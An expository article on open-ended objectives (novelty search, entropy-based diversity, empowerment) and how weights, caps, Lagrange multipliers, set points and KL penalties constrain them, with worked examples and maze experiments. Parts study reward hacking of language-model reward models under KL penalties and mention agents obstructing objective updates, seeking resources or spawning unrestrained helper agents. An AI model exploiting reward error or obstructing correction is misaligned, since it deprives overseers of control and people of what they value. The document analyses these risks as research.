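# Open-ended objectives that reward novelty, diversity or options, and how they are constrained

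## What rewards for novelty, diversity and options are, and why they have no end

An open-ended objective rewards continued novelty, diversity or options and has no state in which it is complete. Objectives in machine learning usually specify such a state, or at least imply one. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze is finished when it gets there. If the robot is instead rewarded for ending each run somewhere new, it has to find another new place on the next run, when one fewer is left.

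Researchers have used such rewards in evolutionary algorithms, in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and in training language models, and some people have proposed them as the final goal of a future superintelligence. In every case an optimiser searches for high scores. The optimiser may be an evolutionary algorithm, a learning rule or an agent that plans ahead. How a strong optimiser responds to a reward for novelty depends a good deal on how the designer measures novelty, so the measures come first.

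### Novelty

Novelty is how different a new thing is from what came before it, by a stated measure of distance. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, built an evolutionary algorithm called novelty search around the following score for a behaviour x:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k earlier behaviours closest to x, so the score is the mean distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. The designer chooses k by experiment and fits the distance measure to the domain. The earlier behaviours come from the current population and from a permanent archive, which admits a behaviour only if its novelty passed a threshold when it first appeared.

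Suppose that a robot's behaviour is the spot where it stops, that k is 3, and that the three nearest earlier stopping places are 1, 2 and 6 metres away. Its novelty is the average of these distances, which is 3. If the archive stores that spot and another robot stops there in the next generation, the three nearest distances become 0, 1 and 2, so the same behaviour now scores 1.

The choice of what to count as behaviour matters as much as the formula. If only the place where a robot stops counts, thousands of different control programs are treated as the same behaviour. Lehman and Stanley point out that, for a two-legged robot, the score at first rewards falling over in new ways. Once the search has used those up, the robot can only do something new by staying upright for a while.

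### Diversity

Diversity is how many different kinds a collection holds, allowing for how common and how alike they are. The usual starting point is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the collection, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Four equally common kinds give 2 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which kind a random specimen belongs to. As a count of kinds, though, bits mislead. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, wrote for ecologists who had been treating the two as the same thing: eight equally common species have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4, yet almost any biologist would call the larger community twice as diverse. His remedy is to convert entropy into an effective number of kinds, the number of equally common kinds that would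 have the same entropy:

D = 2^H

Four equally common kinds have an effective number of 4. If the shares are instead a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits and the effective number to about 3.4.

This effective number is one of a family of measures that differ in a parameter, the order, which sets how much rare kinds count. At order 0 the measure simply counts the kinds, so the uneven collection above still scores 4. At order 1 each kind counts in proportion to its share, which gives 3.4. At order 2 common kinds dominate and the score drops to 2.9. An ecologist can choose an order by taste or purpose, but for an optimiser the choice changes which actions raise the score. Under order 0, a single specimen of a new kind adds a full point, while under order 2 it adds almost nothing until the kind becomes common. None of these measures accounts for how alike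 the kinds are. Similarity-sensitive measures do, which matters for the proposal to have a superintelligence maximise diversity.

### Options

Options are the future states that an agent could still reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in sight, because owning it leaves more things open to them. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, turns this into a number. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations:

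E = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the action or sequence of actions, S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once the action is known. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions. An agent that computes its empowerment therefore works out what it could bring about, without having to do it.

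When each action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The standard illustration is a grid where an agent can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. On an open floor, five moves can take it to 61 different squares, which is 5.9 bits. At the closed end of a long corridor, five moves can take it to only 6 squares, or 2.6 bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment will leave the corridor. Empowerment is zero when nothing the agent does makes any difference it can sense, which Salge and colleagues treat as the equivalent of death.

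Unlike a reward for novelty, empowerment gives an agent no reason to explore anything new if it already knows its surroundings well and has many options.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

People call all of these rewards unbounded, and they mean at least three things by it. The score may have no maximum. The baseline may move, so that past successes no longer count. Or the reward may not limit the means the optimiser uses or how fast it changes things.

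Whether a score has a maximum often depends on something outside the formula, such as whether the list of kinds is fixed. Entropy over a fixed list of n kinds is at most log₂ n, which it reaches when all the kinds are equally common. For four kinds, the maximum is 2 bits. Once an optimiser reaches an even spread, it can't increase this reward any further.

If the optimiser can add kinds to the list, the score has no upper limit. Each doubling of the number of kinds raises the maximum by one bit: eight kinds allow 3 bits, sixteen allow 4, and about a thousand allow 10. Gains in bits therefore slow as kinds are added, but they never stop, and the maximum effective number keeps rising at a steady rate. An optimiser that controls the labels can also raise its score without changing the collection. Jost describes what happens if a biologist divides every species into males and females and counts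 each sex as a separate species. The effective number exactly doubles, whatever the species' shares were. This is a sensible property for a measure, but it lets such an optimiser double its score just by relabelling.

Empowerment also has a ceiling that depends on conditions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives it as T · log₂|A| bits for T steps with |A| possible actions at each. Five steps with five possible moves allow at most 11.6 bits, and the agent on the open floor gets about half of that because many routes end on the same square. A fixed body and a fixed horizon cap the score. New limbs, new tools or a longer horizon raise the cap, so an agent that can acquire them has a reason to do so. For continuous actions and sensors, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds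 noise to the sensor in its calculation to keep the capacity finite.

The moving baseline applies above all to novelty. A varied collection stays varied if nobody changes it, and an agent in the middle of an open floor keeps its options while it stands still. But with novelty, every success that enters the archive lowers the score of the next attempt like it, which creates what Lehman and Stanley call "a constant pressure to do something new". This holds even where the score has a maximum. In a room ten metres across, no two stopping places can be farther apart than the room's diagonal, yet no arrangement of robots ends the search. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* suggests that when the room fills up, individuals push first into unexplored areas and then back into explored ones, because they are never spread perfectly evenly and some areas are always a little emptier than the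 rest.

The formulas set no limit on means because distance, share and reachable state all describe results. None of the three scores includes a term for what the optimiser used up, broke or displaced on the way, or for how quickly it did so. A robot that walks to a new spot earns the same novelty as one that knocks down a wall to get there. Of the three meanings of "no end", this one bears most directly on safety, and it would remain even if the score had a ceiling and the baseline stayed fixed.

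Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, define open-endedness by how much an agent must learn about its environment rather than by how much reward it can earn. They study bandits, the standard model of repeated choice, in which an agent picks an action, receives a noisy reward and picks again. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep reaching higher levels of reward for which the minimum information required grows in proportion to time. An environment with finitely many actions cannot be open-ended, because identifying the best of |A| actions takes at most log |A| units of information. Some environments with infinitely many actions and unlimited rewards also fail to meet the definition.

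Their example of an environment that passes, the "insatiable" bandit, amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, and about one in six is useful. The agent may turn on any finite set of them, so there is always another useful switch to find. A variant in which the reward is only ever 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so capping the reward does not end the search.

In the same example, Thompson sampling can fail in two opposite ways. This standard method draws one plausible set of values from its current probability estimates and acts as if those values were true. If the designer leaves the row of switches unlimited, the method breaks down because every draw contains infinitely many promising switches. No finite choice is best, and the expected reward per step sinks towards minus infinity as the method considers more switches. If the designer cuts the row off at a fixed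 length, the method works but soon has nothing more to learn. Zhu and Van Roy get lasting progress only from a modified version.

### Open-endedness as surprise that an observer can learn from

A separate literature tries to define when a whole system is open-ended, regardless of what it is rewarded for. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) requires only that, at any time, the process will later generate something new from an observer's perspective. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things. The observer decides what counts as new, so a screen of random dots might well qualify.

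Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, closed that gap with a definition that others have since taken up. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer watches, and after seeing the first t artifacts uses a statistical model to predict a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

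- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, an observer who stops learning today will always find some later artifact harder to predict, while one who keeps learning predicts any given artifact better the more of its predecessors he has seen. Prediction error measures novelty here, as distance does in novelty search. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to foresee and quantum mechanics harder still, but each step makes more sense to someone who has read about the earlier ones.

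A source of pure randomness can satisfy the novelty condition or the learnability condition, but not both. Steady noise on a detuned television fails the novelty condition, although a naive measure of newness would rate it very highly because every frame is unlike the last. No single frame is predictable, but later frames are on average no harder to predict than earlier ones, and once the observer has learned the distribution, there is nothing more to find out. If someone keeps switching the set to new channels, each with its own arbitrary statistics, surprise returns with each switch and the novelty condition can hold. Learnability then fails because earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not reduce the prediction error.

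Hughes and colleagues leave the choice of observer open in their definition, and they treat this as a strength. Someone reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order might find it open-ended until their memory filled up, after which they would forget the definition of a derivative before reaching the chain rule. The judgment also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of simulated task variants, kept surprising its observers for about a month of training and then levelled off, limited by the range of tasks and the size of its network. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it finitely open-ended.

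Neither condition, novelty or learnability, requires usefulness. Hughes and colleagues concede that an open-ended system may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, and Zhu and Van Roy object that a stream of novel, learnable strategies need not make an agent better at anything. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) adopt the definition and warn that if there are always later artifacts that today's observer would predict less well, a safety check on today's artifacts provides little evidence that later ones are safe. This inference needs an extra premise, because an artifact can be hard to predict but harmless, and Sheth and colleagues grant that novelty and learnability alone do not imply misalignment. They are still right that a fixed reward at least gives an overseer grounds to expect high-scoring behaviour over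 low-scoring behaviour, whereas an open-ended system gives no comparable basis for prediction.

### Why people want such objectives

The case for open-ended objectives begins with the fact that a fixed goal can mislead the search for it. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the fingers pull apart. Escaping requires first pushing the fingers further in, a move that a score rewarding only visible progress would discard. They call such problems deceptive. In their maze experiments, a search that ignored the goal found it more reliably than one that aimed at it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the problem is worse for more ambitious goals, because the further away a goal is, the less a small improvement in the score reveals about the path to it.

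Discovery is harder still, because nobody can specify the target in advance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) takes biological evolution as the precedent, an undirected search that led to human intelligence in one branch of life. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, presented building a comparable process as a grand challenge in its own right. Hughes and colleagues argue that no system could be superhuman across the board without open-endedness, because a model trained on fixed data eventually has nothing new to show anyone who has learned that data. Evolution shows that such a search can succeed. But it is a single precedent, and an extremely slow and wasteful one, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

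Lehman and Stanley raised the worry that their search might wander forever if the space of new behaviours is unboundedly vast. They answered that the domain limits that space. A two-legged robot can do only so many things, because physics and its own body rule out the rest, and a crude enough description of behaviour reduces the possibilities to a manageable number. This is a good answer for a simulated robot in a walled maze, but it depends entirely on the limits staying in place. An optimiser that can rebuild its surroundings, lengthen the list of kinds or acquire new actions can loosen those limits.

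## Weights, constraints and regularisers, with a worked example

If the environment does not limit an optimiser, the designer has to, usually with a weight, a constraint or a regulariser. A weight is a number that sets how much one term of an objective counts relative to the others, so a designer can reduce the open-ended term's influence without removing it. A constraint is a condition the system must meet, however much reward it forgoes by doing so. Examples include budgets, speed limits and the pass-or-fail minimal criteria in some versions of novelty search. A regulariser is a penalty that grows as the system moves away from a reference point, such as its earlier behaviour or the state of the world before it acted.

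### An agent that chooses how much to change

Suppose that an agent chooses one number, x, which is how much of the world it changes. At x = 0 it leaves everything alone. It earns w times x for novelty, where w is the weight, and it pays for the harm it does:

value = w · x − harm(x)

This example is much simpler than any real system. It assumes that novelty is proportional to change, and that the agent knows the harm in advance and picks the best x within its reach.

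Harm might level off as the agent changes more of its surroundings. If people care about only a limited number of things there, further change does little extra damage once the agent has ruined most of them. For example, if x units of change do 10x/(1 + x) units of harm, one unit of change does 5 units of harm, nine units do 9, and the total never reaches 10.

At w = 1, nine units of change bring a reward of 9 and a penalty of 9. Any smaller change loses value, with the worst loss, 4.7, at about 2.2 units. Above nine units, the net gain grows without limit, because each further unit adds 1 to the reward and almost no harm. An agent that can change at most 8 units will therefore change nothing, while an agent that can change a thousand will change them all.

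Cutting the weight to 0.1 moves the threshold from 9 to 99. The threshold is at 10/w − 1, so there is one for every positive weight, and a small weight protects only against agents that can't reach the threshold. A weak agent will sit still at either weight, so a designer who tests one learns nothing about a stronger agent. The type of optimiser also matters. A learning rule that starts at 0 and takes only small steps that raise its score never crosses the losing stretch, but a planner that compares distant options can jump over it.

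If harm grows as 0.1x² instead, each unit of change does more harm than the one before. The agent stops where the harm from a little more change would equal the reward for it, which is at x = 5w. That gives 5 units at w = 1 and half a unit at w = 0.1. As a designer would hope, the weight sets a finite amount of change, and lowering the weight reduces that amount in proportion.

This second harm term and 10x/(1 + x) are both regularisers, since each grows with every step away from the unchanged world. But 10x/(1 + x) does not stop the agent, because a regulariser can do so only if it eventually grows faster than the open-ended reward.

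### What a cap does

A cap on x is a constraint. With the harm that levels off and w = 1, the agent makes no change under a cap of 5, because every change it is allowed to make loses value. Under a cap of 20, it sets x to 20, for a net value of 10.5 and 9.5 units of harm, nearly all the harm it could ever do.

The agent does nothing when the cap is below 9 and uses the whole allowance when it is above 9, so no cap produces a moderate change at this weight. A designer who cautiously raises the cap from 5 to 8 sees no effect, but at 10 the agent changes 10 units. To get 5 units of change, the designer would have to raise the weight and keep the cap at 5. At w = 2 the threshold falls to 4, so a cap of 5 yields 5 units of change.

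Over-constraining means setting limits so tight that useful exploration or change stops. The cap of 5 looks generous but does this, and it has the same effect in practice as a cap of 0. Under-constraining means setting limits so loose that the open-ended term overrides what the designer wanted to keep. The cap of 20 does this if the designer wanted to keep most of what the agent ruined, and so does a weight of 0.1 if the agent can change a thousand units. Whether a limit is too tight or too loose depends on what the designer wanted. A designer who valued 20 units of novelty above 9.5 units of harm would find the cap of 20 acceptable.

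### Limiting the harm itself: Lagrange multipliers

A designer can also cap the harm rather than the amount of change. Suppose harm is 0.1x², the agent earns w · x for novelty, and harm now affects the agent's choice only through a cap of 2.5. The agent goes to x = 5, where harm is exactly 2.5, for any positive w.

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns such a rule into a price. It combines the reward and the limit in one expression:

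L = w · x − λ · (0.1x² − 2.5)

The multiplier λ is the amount subtracted from the agent's objective for each unit of harm. The agent's best choice is x = 5w/λ, so λ must equal w to keep x at 5. A fixed penalty keeps λ at 1, so when w doubles, x doubles and the harm quadruples.

| Weight w | x with a fixed penalty (λ = 1) | Harm with a fixed penalty | x with "harm at most 2.5" | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
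| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The right penalty weight λ is usually unknown in advance, so an algorithm has to find it. In the simplest rule, which Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe in *Position*, the algorithm raises λ after each step in proportion to how far harm exceeds the limit, and lowers it, though never below zero, when harm is below the limit. With w = 2, a starting λ of 1 and an adjustment rate of 0.1, the agent first chooses x = 10, which does 10 units of harm, 7.5 above the limit. λ then rises to 1.75 and x falls to 5.7. After another round they are 1.83 and 5.5, and they settle towards 2 and 5. Setting the adjustment rate to zero gives a fixed penalty.

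Ramirez and colleagues argue that deep learning should stop using fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. One of their reasons is that the right penalty may not exist. They prove that when the objective and the constraint are convex (bowl-shaped, in a minimisation problem), some fixed penalty coefficient reproduces the constrained solution, as λ = w does above. For other shapes, there may be no such coefficient. In their counterexample, every coefficient below a certain value produces a solution that violates the limit, and every coefficient above it produces one that stays much further within the limit than required.

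Harm that levels off has the same problem. Limiting harm to 2.5 permits up to a third of a unit of change, but no weight on harm makes a third of a unit the agent's best choice, because at any weight the agent can score higher by making a large enough change. The limit also needs to be set carefully. A limit of 9.5 permits 19 units of change, 9.9 permits 99, and 10 permits any amount, since harm never reaches 10.

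They also point out that a search over fixed penalties took seven full training runs to meet a requirement that at least half of a network's parameters be zero, whereas a constrained method can need only one. They worry about accountability too, because lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, while loosening a stated limit is visible to anyone who reads it.

They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a model may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data, and that a penalty is good enough for expressing a mere preference. In their own counterexample, the price adjustment worked only with a sufficiently strong damping term. For an open-ended objective, though, the table gives a good reason to prefer a limit on harm, because the limit still holds when the open-ended reward grows, while a fixed penalty has to be retuned each time. Using a limit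 does require a way to measure the harm.

### Objectives with a notion of enough

Another approach is to change the open-ended term itself so that it stops rewarding further increases. A concave objective does this in part, because each extra unit adds less than the one before, as economists usually assume of money. A homeostatic objective, like a body regulating its temperature, has a target value, called a set point, and penalises being above it as well as below.

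The usual penalty is the squared distance from the set point, summed over several objectives. If an agent is 3 units from one set point and 1 unit from another, the penalties are 9 and 1. Moving one unit closer reduces the first penalty by 5 but the second by only 1, so the agent works on whichever objective is furthest from its set point. Once every objective is close to its set point, the agent has little to gain by acting and little reason to acquire more resources. With a linear sum of unbounded rewards, the agent has no such reason to switch objectives or stop acting.

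Concavity alone doesn't keep the reward below the harm. Suppose the agent in the example earns the natural logarithm of 1 + x instead of x, while harm still levels off at 10. The logarithm grows very slowly but has no maximum, so it eventually overtakes the harm. The value of x at which this happens rises from 9 to about 22,000, which would be ample protection unless the agent is capable enough to push x that high.

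A set point does stop it. If the agent's penalty is (x − 5)² for missing a target of 5, plus the same harm, it settles at about 4.9. But the designer chose the target of 5, and with a target of 50 the agent goes to 50 and does 9.8 units of harm.

The main difficulty is that someone must choose a set point for each objective. A badly chosen target can make the agent neglect what the target was meant to protect, or damage other things in pursuit of a value it can't reach. A set point also limits the result rather than the effort. An agent with a target of exactly 100 paperclips in a bin can keep making that count slightly more certain, by guarding the bin or by building a second agent that works on the problem without restraint. The natural remedy is to add set points for effort and side effects, but someone must choose those too.

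A set point for novelty limits only how fast an agent seeks new things. An agent with a set point of one new thing a day must still find a new one every day.

### When the objective leaves something out

In the worked example, the objective penalises all the harm the agent does. A real objective would penalise only the kinds of harm its designers had thought of and could measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed what happens to the kinds of harm an objective omits.

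In this model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all attributes draw on shared resources, so at the limit of what is feasible, more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The agent improves its own objective step by step and eventually approaches the highest feasible value.

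Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. People value four attributes equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the agent raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total that people care about falls from 20 to 14.1. They found the same pattern for every pair of attributes, so including diversity in the objective does not prevent the loss. An agent rewarded for diversity alone would raise it to 10 and reduce the other three to zero.

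They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute its objective omits ends at its floor. How bad this is depends on how low the floors are. A second, stronger theorem applies to worlds where moving far enough in any direction makes things either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns and its cost does not fall away. In such worlds, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds however the agent optimises, and it requires no malice or error on the agent's part.

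The argument depends heavily on the assumption of shared resources. If something people cared about used none of the resources needed for the attributes in the objective, the agent would gain nothing by reducing it. But the assumption is plausible for an agent that earns novelty by changing as much as it can, since nearly everything people want to keep is made of something the agent could change.

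Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to constrain the agent to keep every attribute its objective doesn't mention at its starting value. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the designer has to protect many attributes without knowing what they are. Proposals to penalise an agent for changing which states remain reachable are meant to avoid this problem. The second remedy is to let people replace the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most. This works only if the agent wastes nothing, does not obstruct the updates, and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

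In a later paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses when it is harmful to maximise a simplified stand-in for value, such as test scores for education or citation counts for good research. According to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Neth found the 2021 model insightful but too narrow, because an objective can be too simple even if it omits nothing people care about.

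Cross and colleagues then analysed that case, giving the agent an objective that rises with every attribute people value but trades them off at different rates than people do. In one example, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent will end at a point where neither can improve without a loss in the other, but it may serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. They prove exactly when this can happen: if people value some such point at or below a given level, then some objective that includes every attribute drives the world to that point.

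That theorem is about which objectives exist, and Cross and colleagues say it gives no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. It does mean that adding a term for everything people value would not make an open-ended objective safe, because the weights between the terms could still be wrong. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard the agent optimises. For example, a quantilizer picks an action from the top few per cent instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

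Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider objectives that judge outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them, as rewards for novelty, diversity and options do. Under their conditions, writing a safe version of such an objective for a sufficiently capable agent would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world.

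Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe in their model and even produces good outcomes. The worked example has a smaller margin for error. When harm levels off, an agent with too short a reach does nothing, and an agent with a longer one does nearly all the possible harm. The room between the two depends on the shape of the harm curve, which the designer may not know. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also calls for a principled limit on optimisation because, it argues, training never yields a system that satisfies even its stated objective exactly. Its argument that this leads to loss of control depends on the further assumption that capable agents with different goals will seek the same means, such as resources.

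### The KL penalty and when it fails

A designer who can't list everything worth keeping can instead charge a system for departing from behaviour that was acceptable. For language models the standard charge is the KL penalty, named after Kullback and Leibler. It is a regulariser based on the divergence of a model's output probabilities from those of a reference model, usually the same model before the latest training. If the model gives output x with probability P(x) and the reference model gives it with probability Q(x), the divergence is

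KL = sum over all x of P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

and training maximises the expected reward minus β times this sum, where β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference model gives two replies equally often and the trained model gives them 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the trained model always gives the same one, it is 1 bit. Always giving a reply that the reference model gives once in a million times costs about 20 bits.

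However, the penalty is only 0.12 bits if the model gives that one-in-a-million reply 1 per cent of the time. If a faulty reward scores the reply at 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when a model can exploit this without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and find that whether the model can exploit the error without limit depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare.

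An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that the reference model's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. The trained model can raise its average reward by at least 10 by producing outputs that score above t a fraction 10/t of the time. This requires a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.2 bits when t is a thousand and about 0.0004 bits when t is a million, so the same gain requires less divergence as t grows. If the chance instead falls exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence stays at about 14 bits however large t is, because the model needs such outputs less often as t grows but each one adds proportionally more divergence.

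Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any positive divergence, however small, some model within that divergence exceeds the target. When usefulness is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, such a model can exceed the target without being any more useful than the reference model. But if usefulness and error are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes the best model under it as useful as one likes.

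The theorem doesn't depend on what the reward measures, so it can also apply to a reward for novelty. Entropy over a fixed list of kinds has a maximum, so it can't be heavy-tailed, but a distance with no maximum could be.

This failure may not happen in practice. The theorem shows that bad models with a small divergence exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of text sequences, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. If a model had used the highest-scoring input 1 per cent of the time, this would have added more than 13 nats (about 19 bits) of divergence and raised the reward by only 0.026. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and they expect that future sources of reward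 may well have heavier tails.

The reassuring half of the theory assumes that error and usefulness are independent. Kwa and colleagues doubt this, and give an example where optimisation fails even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of usefulness. Only mediocre outputs have errors, and these vary widely, so selecting for the very highest scores picks mediocre outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores. They think such dependence may explain why usefulness fell under hard optimisation in earlier experiments, even though the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

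Capping the size of the reward would prevent the runaway, but extreme rewards sometimes reflect real differences in outcome. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL penalty with the Rényi divergence, a related measure with an adjustable order. When the order is above 1, it penalises occasional large departures far more than KL does. At order 2, giving the one-in-a-million reply 1 per cent of the time produces a divergence of 6.7 bits, compared with 0.12 under KL. For a class of rewards that includes some heavy tails, though not those that fall as a power of t, a fixed limit on this divergence prevents the measured reward from growing without bound. The guarantee applies only to the measured reward,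 so a model can stay within the limit and still be no more useful than before.

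## Novelty search in mazes and the minimal criteria that limit it

Researchers have tested novelty search mostly in mazes. Mazes suit these tests because their walls limit where a robot can go, and an experimenter can remove a wall to see how the search performs without it.

### How the algorithm works

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks that steer a simulated robot. Six of the robot's sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four show the direction of the goal. The network's two outputs turn the robot and push it forward. The networks start small and gain neurons and connections over the generations, so simple behaviours usually come before complicated ones.

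The search repeats five steps:

1. Each robot runs in the maze for a fixed time, and the program records a description of its behaviour. In the main experiments this is only the spot where the robot stops.
2. The program works out each robot's novelty, its mean distance from the nearest stopping places in the current population and the archive. The maze experiments use squared distances.
3. Any robot whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive.
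4. The robots with the highest novelty reproduce, with random changes to their networks.
5. The program checks whether any robot has reached the goal, and stops if one has.

The goal therefore decides when the search ends but has no effect on which robots reproduce.

In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen ran each version of novelty search 180 times, 30 times in each of six mazes. Adding a few randomly picked robots to the archive in each generation generally found the goal more often and spread the search more evenly than adding the most novel ones. Scoring novelty by the average distance to the 15 nearest neighbours did well with every kind of archive. The worst version had no archive and averaged the distance over the whole population, which favours robots on the outskirts over robots that fill a gap in the middle. Raising the mutation rate of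 the robots' networks made them explore the maze less evenly, so the spread comes from selecting for novelty and not from random variation alone.

### Success rates in closed mazes

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with two alternatives that used the same robots and settings. One rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, a kind of task score that evolutionary researchers call fitness. The other gave every robot a random score, to check that novelty search did more than drift at random. A run succeeded if a robot stopped within five units of the goal before the search had tried 250,000 robots.

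The experiments used two mazes, both with dead ends that lead towards the goal. In the medium maze, a robot has to weave along a more difficult path to get past them. In the hard maze, it has to pass through areas much further from the goal before reaching it. The experiments also included several variants of the hard maze.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
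| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, archive limited to 250 robots | 40 of 40 | – | – |
| Hard, behaviour described only by distance to the goal | 11 of 40 | – | – |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average to find a solution, against 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness. Its successful networks were also simpler, with about 25 connections instead of 67. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than scoring at random. (A later passage of the paper counts four successes there instead of three, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

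Lehman and Stanley built the hard maze to mislead a search that heads for the goal, so novelty search's 39 successes against 3 for goal-directed search do not indicate how it would do on an ordinary problem. Its advantage shrinks as tasks become less misleading. The result does show that a search can find the goal reliably even when its reward contains no information about the goal, at least when the robot has few other places to go.

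Novelty search still worked when the program described each robot's behaviour in much more or much less detail. Performance did not drop significantly when the program recorded 200 positions along each robot's route instead of only the last, although the extra detail could have swamped the search with trivial differences. To test cruder descriptions, Lehman and Stanley laid grids of 24 different sizes over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. With the worst grid, which had 16 squares, the search still found the goal after about 117,000 robots on average, roughly three times as many as usual.

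Describing a robot only by its distance from the goal harmed the search far more. Two robots can stop 50 units from the goal, one in a dead end and the other on the only route to the goal. This description treats their behaviour as the same, so once the search has found the dead end, a robot that finds the route gets a low novelty score.

A description can also distinguish behaviours by differences that don't matter to the task. In one simulation, five robots had to share a charging station. Novelty search did better when the description held only the robots' average energy and the number still running at the end. Adding how much they moved and how far they stayed from the charger made its results significantly worse, even though the description still had only four numbers. Many behaviours now counted as new but did nothing to keep the group running. Gomes (2013) describes the general problem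 as effort spent "exploring novel but unfruitful regions of the behaviour space".

### What happens when the robot can leave

The outer walls of the hard maze kept such regions small. To test how much the search depended on these walls, Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, so a robot could travel into a large empty area outside. They then ran novelty search and the search for closeness 100 times each.

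Novelty search reached the goal in only 5 of the 100 runs. Rewarding closeness did so in 2, which is not a significant difference. Removing two walls had therefore eliminated almost all of novelty search's advantage, though it hadn't improved the results of rewarding closeness.

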